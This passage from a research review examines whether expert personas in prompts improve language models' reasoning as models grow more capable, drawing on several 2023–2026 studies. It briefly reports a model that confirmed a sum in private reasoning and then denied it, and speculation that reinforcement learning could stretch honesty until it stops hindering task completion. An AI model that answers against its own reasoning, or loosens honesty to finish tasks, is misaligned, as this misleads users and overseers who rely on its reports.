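If post-training mainly elicits abilities the base model already has, the Assistant already has most of the benefit that an expert persona once offered. That would explain why such personas helped GPT-3.5 most on tasks where it did not write out its reasoning unprompted. There would still be room for improvement, since Yue and colleagues found a gap of more than 40 points between the trained models' accuracy on one attempt and the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. But to narrow that gap, a prompt would have to make the correct solution more probable than the wrong ones, and "You are an expert" contains no information about which solution is correct.

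If post-training teaches the model new abilities, some may belong to the Assistant and to no human author. For example, no writer in the pre-training text knew the format in which Claude calls outside tools, so the model had to learn that the Assistant knows it. An expert persona could then make the model worse by selecting a human author who lacks such an ability, though *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained with verifiable rewards respond less to personas. This risk applies only to abilities that the training taught to the Assistant alone. Whether or not post-training teaches new abilities, an expert persona should help little on tasks that the training covered well.

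Some errors would remain under either possibility. *R²A* (2026) distinguishes between selecting a persona and realising it in the text. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. They suggest that the model was trying to portray a knowledgeable Assistant and did it badly. Telling such a model that it is a mathematician changes the persona it selects, but the failure was in realising it.

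### Whether the Assistant will remain a character

Marks and colleagues are confident that the persona selection model explains an important part of how present assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will apply to future ones. They expect training to reuse a model's ability to simulate people because that is easier than building a new source of behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into different limbs. But reinforcement learning can also produce skill without imitating people, as when networks that started from random parameters learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. More post-training gives a language model more opportunity to develop skills in a similar way.

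Marks and colleagues think assistants could become less like characters if developers trained them for work that no person in the training text does, such as interpreting industrial sensors or running equipment at hundreds of sites at once. But pre-training data now includes text about earlier assistants, which gives later models an existing AI character to build on. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, and Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory was no less useful, though they did not measure this.

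Some critics expect the change to be gradual. One forecaster argued in the online discussion that long reinforcement learning would distort the Assistant rather than replace it with another character, for instance by stretching what counts as honest until honesty no longer interfered with finishing a task. The distinction between the character and the model would then start to break down, and the default author would have developed from the people in the training text without resembling any of them. The critic who questioned the evidence from insecure code wanted to test the whole theory more strictly by having its supporters predict surprising results before anyone ran the experiments.

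## Whether the effect shrinks or grows with capability

If post-training has already made the default author careful, expert personas should help today's assistants less than they helped GPT-3.5. But today's assistants are probably better at imitating experts, which should make personas help more. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how a model became more capable.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

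Researchers study the effect of parameter count by comparing models of several sizes from one family, which ideally differ in nothing else. If a model is viewed as a mixture of authors, extra parameters should mainly improve its imitation of each author, which would widen the gap between careful authors and careless ones.

Models can also differ in how much post-training they have had. The cleanest way to study this is to post-train copies of one model in different ways and compare them. Post-training mostly changes how much weight the model gives to the default author.

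A model can also belong to a newer generation, which usually means more post-training and different training text, and often a different size. Users can compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 to learn what to expect from a persona today, but the comparison doesn't show which of these changes caused any difference in the persona's effect.

The effect of personas could plausibly change in three ways as models become more capable. It might grow, because better imitation makes expert personas more helpful and low-skill personas more harmful. It might shrink, if the default author is already good and a short prompt can no longer displace it. Or it might become lopsided, if the default author is good but easy to displace, so that expert personas add little while low-skill personas still noticeably worsen reasoning.

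In the theory section's worked example, the gain from a cue grew as the model got better at imitating careful authors, then shrank once post-training had made them the default, although a harmful cue could still do damage. Early results on lightly post-trained models fit the hypothesis that the effect grows with capability. Buggy examples hurt larger versions of Codex more than smaller ones, and larger versions of GPT-3 repeated more misconceptions than smaller ones did.

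### Nine models from 2 to 72 billion parameters

Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran the broadest test of model size. They used Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion) and Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 72 billion). Each model answered 21,575 questions across 27 tasks covering school and competition mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions and 14 academic subjects.

They compared fixed experts, which are the same for every question in a task (such as "an expert in biology"), with tailored experts, which depend on the question. Gemma 2 27B generated three increasingly specific descriptions of the tailored expert for each question. For a question about waking a sleepwalker, their sample descriptions are an expert in human health, one in sleep disorders and one in somnambulism.

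The first of their three measures, expertise advantage, is the gain from an expert persona over no persona, and it should not be negative. Robustness is the same difference for the most harmful irrelevant persona, and it should be zero. Fidelity is Kendall's rank correlation between the expected and actual rankings of personas, and it should be positive. This correlation equals the share of persona pairs in the expected order minus the share in the reverse order.

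Fidelity was calculated for the persona's level of education, how precisely its expertise is described, and how well that expertise matches the subject. An algebra expert should do better on algebra than a geometry expert, who should do better than a historian.

The persona helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B did best. No tailored expert significantly lowered its accuracy on any task, and experts at the middle level of precision raised it on 10 of the 27. With Gemma 2 27B, the most precise experts lowered accuracy on six tasks and raised it on three. Expertise tended to help in history and hurt in physics and engineering.

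Counting "no significant difference" as a success is reasonable when testing whether expert personas do harm, but it does not show that they have no effect. One task has only 200 logic puzzles. If a persona changed whether the model was right on 20 of them, it would have to correct at least 15 answers and spoil at most 5 for the improvement to be significant on a standard test. A real change of four points in either direction could therefore easily go unnoticed.

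Irrelevant persona details could lower a model's accuracy by almost 30 points. Larger models were no less vulnerable to them. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version lost accuracy on 16 of the 27 tasks when given the worst name, and its 70-billion-parameter version lost accuracy on 16 when given the worst colour.

The researchers estimated the effect of model size with regressions that allowed for differences between families and tasks. Larger models gained more from tailored experts and more reliably ranked experts by how well they matched the subject. Size had no significant effect on the gain from fixed experts, on robustness, or on fidelity to education or precision. Each family had only three sizes, so the regressions could have missed modest trends.

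The result for tailored experts is the best evidence for the growth hypothesis in instruction-tuned models, but larger models may simply be better at using the hints in a precise description, whatever persona the prompt assigns. For example, "an expert in modular arithmetic" indicates which method to use. For a task in which the model must accept a passage that may be false, one sample prompt describes an expert in applying such passages "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is almost an instruction for getting the right answer.

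When imitating levels of education, the largest Llama and Gemma models followed the expected order in 51% to 88% of tasks. The smaller ones and all the Qwen models, including the one with 72 billion parameters, mostly showed no significant order. So this ability does not seem to depend on size alone. Qwen's post-training might have made its default author harder to displace, though the experiment did not test this.

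Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried three ways to prevent the harm. They instructed the model to use its persona's expertise and ignore irrelevant attributes, had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, and combined the two. These remedies made matters worse in smaller models, but in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B they brought the effect of irrelevant details closer to zero and preserved the benefit of expert personas. Revising an earlier answer also made education and expertise matter less, probably because the model stuck to what it had already written. A user who wants only accuracy can avoid the harm from an irrelevant name more simply by leaving it out.

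An older result also suggests that complicated persona prompts need a strong model. In 2023, Wang and colleagues had one model invent several personas for a task, such as a subject expert and a member of the intended audience, and simulate them working on it together. They tested this method on trivia-based creative writing, the word game Codenames and logic puzzles. The method helped GPT-4 but not weaker models. GPT-4 differed from the weaker models in more than size, and a model that loses track of a long simulated discussion cannot benefit from it, even if it imitates each speaker well.

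### Changing personality from the inside

A model has to understand a prompt before the prompt can affect it, and larger models understand prompts better. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on this understanding by changing the models' internal activity directly. They found neurons associated with high or low levels of five personality traits, including openness and extraversion, and strengthened or suppressed those neurons in Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters.

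The effect on two reasoning benchmarks was largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, but on an instruction-following test it stayed strong at every size. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes more robust to personality as models get larger.

The rise and fall resembles the worked example, and a ceiling effect cannot explain all of it. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 78% on BBH, one of the reasoning benchmarks, which left plenty of room for a harmful personality to lower the score. But the same intervention might perturb a larger network less.

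It is also doubtful that personality caused the changes. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten settings lowered accuracy on BBH, and all ten improved instruction following on average. Since even opposite settings, such as high and low extraversion, moved accuracy in the same direction, part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the neurons at all. None of the settings represented expertise, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily reasoning is disturbed than of whether an expert persona can improve it.

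### What verifiable-reward training does to personas

*PerMix-RLVR*, published in April 2026, examines post-training more directly. The researchers gave models 16 personas, including a mathematics expert, a lawyer, a kindergartener and someone described as dumb. Each model's stability score is its accuracy with its worst persona divided by its accuracy with its best, so a score of 1 means that the choice of persona made no difference. The table shows the scores on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

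| Family | Stability at each size, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.88 (0.6), 0.97 (1.7), 0.97 (4), 0.96 (8), 0.97 (32) |
| Llama 3 | 0.50 (1), 0.71 (8), 0.93 (70) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.50 (1), 0.70 (4), 0.87 (12), 0.92 (27) |

Larger models were generally more stable, and Qwen3 was more stable than the others at nearly every size. Its developer trained the 32-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards and trained the smaller ones to imitate either that model or a larger Qwen3 model. Llama's training used no verifiable rewards, and Gemma's used a mixture of rewards. The researchers think training with verifiable rewards makes models less sensitive to personas, though the families differ in many other ways.

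The stability score also exaggerates the advantage of accurate models because it is a ratio. A ten-point drop in accuracy gives a stability of 0.50 if it is from 20% to 10%, but 0.89 if it is from 90% to 80%. With most personas, the smallest Qwen3 model solved about 47% of the problems and the smallest Llama about 16%, so Qwen3 would have scored higher even if personas had lowered both models' accuracy by the same number of points.

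Accuracy with individual personas is more informative. Llama 3.3 70B scored 71.8% as a mathematics expert, 71.8% as a lawyer and 72.6% as a carpenter, but only 67.5% with the persona described as dumb. This is the lopsided pattern, since subject expertise added nothing and the low-skill persona lowered accuracy by about 4 points. The older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost about 8 points with the same persona, scoring 36% compared with about 44% for most of the others. Qwen3 32B barely changed, scoring 81.9% with that persona and between 82% and 83% with most others. The harm from a low-skill persona therefore also seems to shrink with capability, at least on these problems.

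To isolate the effect of post-training, the researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same school mathematics problems in different ways. The table shows each model's accuracy on MATH500, which was not used in training. The last column shows how well each model stayed in character in a separate role-playing test, as judged by two other language models.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Gap in points | Average | Staying in character |
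|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.6% | 46.0% | 17.4 | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Worked solutions | 30.3% | 37.2% | 6.9 | 34.6% | 2.53 |
| Verifiable rewards | 34.0% | 49.6% | 15.6 | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| Verifiable rewards with random personas | 41.0% | 48.6% | 7.6 | 47.1% | 3.41 |

Ordinary verifiable-reward training raised accuracy with every kind of persona but narrowed the gap by less than two points. On easy programming problems, the gap widened slightly, from 7.9 to 8.5 points. The controlled experiment therefore supports a much weaker claim than the comparison of families does. The training was also only a single pass through the school problems, so it may not show what months of reinforcement learning do to a commercial model.

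The training also made the model slightly worse at staying in character. Qwen3 32B had a similar weakness. When it and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved problems as a kindergartener, a judge found Llama more childlike in 50% of comparisons and Qwen3 in 33%. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to encourage a childlike voice, and can discourage it if that voice leads to mistakes.

The proposed remedy puts a randomly chosen persona before each training problem and still rewards only correct answers. With personas that had not appeared in training, this more than halved the gap and matched the average accuracy of ordinary training with verifiable rewards. The best persona did slightly worse than before, so the benefit came from improving the bad personas. The model also stayed in character more consistently, although the reward did not depend on this.

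### Why a smaller gap can be a ceiling effect

The mathematics behind the remedy is close to the author mixture, with styles of answering in place of authors. In an idealised version, training gives each style a new weight according to the rule

new weight ∝ old weight × [1 + (k − 1) · μ]

Here μ is the probability that the model reasons correctly in that style, and k is a number above 1 that grows as developers let training move the model further from its starting point. Training thus favours styles that lead to right answers. If the persona is in the prompt during training, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer with that persona by k.

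Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 9, so training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 9. On one problem, the model is right 60% of the time with an expert persona and 30% with a low-skill one. Training raises these rates to 93.1% and 79.4%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 13.7. On a harder problem, training raises the rates from 5% and 2% to 32.1% and 15.5%, which widens the gap from 3 points to 16.6.

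The same training shrank the gap in scores between the personas on one problem and widened it on the other. It multiplied the odds for both personas by 9, so the ratio between their odds did not change on either problem. The first gap shrank only because both scores were approaching 100%. In a test on problems that newer models nearly always solve, personas will therefore appear to have stopped mattering, whether or not they still matter on harder ones.

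Results on harder problems are consistent with this but too noisy to settle it. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, the stability of Qwen3 32B was 0.67, compared with 0.97 on easier problems, and that of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.71, compared with 0.93. But with only 30 problems, the best and worst of 16 personas would differ noticeably by chance alone.

### Capable models play weak reasoners badly

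Larger models may not imitate authors better in every respect, since they can be worse at reproducing people's mistakes. In 2022, Aher and colleagues had models answer questions as many different simulated people, and the larger models gave implausibly exact answers where real people would have guessed. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kumar and colleagues on models' failure to simulate personas that contradict their own abilities, such as weak students.

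Developers of teaching software want simulated pupils to test tutors on, and they have run into the same problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared Norwegian fifth-graders' results on a reading test with those of five models told to answer as fifth-graders. The pupils averaged 68.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 97.2% and the older GPT-4o mini 95.8%. By one distance measure, GPT-5.4's results were further from the pupils' than random guessing was.

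*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) tested models without a persona and as students of different abilities. The persona's effect on accuracy showed no steady trend from older models to newer ones. On each of four sets of questions, GPT-5's accuracy varied by at most 1.2 percentage points between prompts. GPT-3.5's varied by up to 3.5 points, but GPT-4o's varied even less than GPT-5's. Personas of stronger students also made almost no difference.

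*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses "competence leakage" for knowledge that a simulated learner is not supposed to have but that appears in its answers. *StudentSim* (2026) describes an earlier idea, the competence paradox, in which a model's pretrained habits of reasoning well and being helpful override the description of a weak student. Post-training could also contribute to this problem, since Kang and colleagues found that base models capture the variety of human replies better than instruction-tuned ones. But a proper test would give the same pupils' questions to base and post-trained versions of one model.

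Part of the problem may be that the model can predict what a weak student would find hard but does not answer like one. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to predict how hard exam questions are for students. When GPT-4.1 was given the role of a weak student, its F1 score for identifying hard questions rose from 0.189 to 0.575, while small Llama 2 models responded less to the change of role. GPT-4.1's improvement may reflect better imitation by a more capable model, but the weak-student role also tended to make models worse at identifying easy questions, so they may just have labeled more questions hard.

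*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked people and models how likely various conclusions were. The models' answers varied less than people's, even when the models were given different personas. In a separate test without personas, Claude Opus 4.6 gave almost exactly the same number each of the 30 times it judged a given conclusion.

This resistance to low-skill cues is useful to someone who wants correct answers, and it counts against both the lopsided hypothesis and the growth hypothesis. But the cues can still do harm. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers about misconceptions to users who seemed less educated, and Llama 3.3 70B lost points on competition mathematics. Those questions are easier to get wrong than a fifth-grade reading test, where wrong answers may be too improbable for a persona to bring out.

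### Models that already reason, and the newest ones

In 2023, role-play helped GPT-3.5 mostly by getting it to write out its reasoning. Many current models do this without being asked, because they have learned to reason at length before they answer. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) compared eight kinds of prompt on ten sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without such reasoning.

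Eight model configurations that did not reason by default averaged 48.3% accuracy when they had to answer with only a letter. Their average rose to 52.7% when they were asked to think step by step, and to 52.5% when they were asked to do so as a reliability engineer. In four configurations that did reason by default, using OpenAI's open models and Qwen3, neither prompt changed accuracy by more than about half a percentage point. A ceiling effect probably doesn't explain this, because average accuracy was below 70% on six of the ten sets.

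This is good evidence that a persona adds little once a model reasons by itself, but only for one persona, a reliability engineer. Reliability engineers study why equipment fails, and most of the questions were about subjects such as medicine, physics and mathematics, so an expert in the right subject might have done better. Preet and colleagues also gave the commercial reasoning models only the plain prompt. Turning on GPT-5.4's reasoning raised its accuracy by 12.7 points, far more than any prompt did in the other models.

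*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Combining a role with a request for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy across tasks and model sizes, and accuracy fell when the researchers removed the word "expert" or replaced it with "amateur". The researchers also ask whether roles still help models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona, expert or not, helped the small reasoning-distilled models they tested on some tasks.

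The newest model in these persona tests appears to be Claude Sonnet 5, which Kassis (2026) used as a coding agent in *mimeo*. Kassis compared the plain agent with agents given a single line naming a well-known expert, a profile of the expert written from a model's memory, or a longer file compiled from the expert's published work. His company makes the tool that compiles these longer files.

Under every condition, the agent found 94% to 97% of the problems planted in engineering tasks. It scored 94% to 100% on 16 new questions that called for the expert's principles. The plain agent already found 95% to 97% of the planted problems, so even a perfect persona could have added only three to five points. Kassis rightly treats this as a failure to measure the effect, not as evidence that there is none.

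The personas did change how the agent wrote. On short requests for advice, judges picked the right expert from four names much more often than the 25% expected by chance. When Kassis attached several pages of evidence to the same requests, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Material about the task seems to weaken the persona's influence, much as the moves in a long chess game can outweigh the players' names at the top of the record.

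The personas may also have worsened calibration. Kassis asked 20 questions about obscure positions the experts had taken. The plain agent never attributed a wrong position to them, and declined to answer when it could not identify the position. With the one-line persona, it named a position the record did not support on one to three questions, depending on which of four models graded the answers. With the profile from memory, it did so on three or four. These counts are too small to be significant by themselves, but the pattern was the same with all four graders. Speaking as the expert apparently made the agent less likely to decline when it could not identify the expert's position.

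Kassis proposes that the next test use decisions where an expert's documented view differs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work. In such a test, a persona could change the answer. Showing that it improved the answer would also require cases where later events had proved the expert right or wrong.
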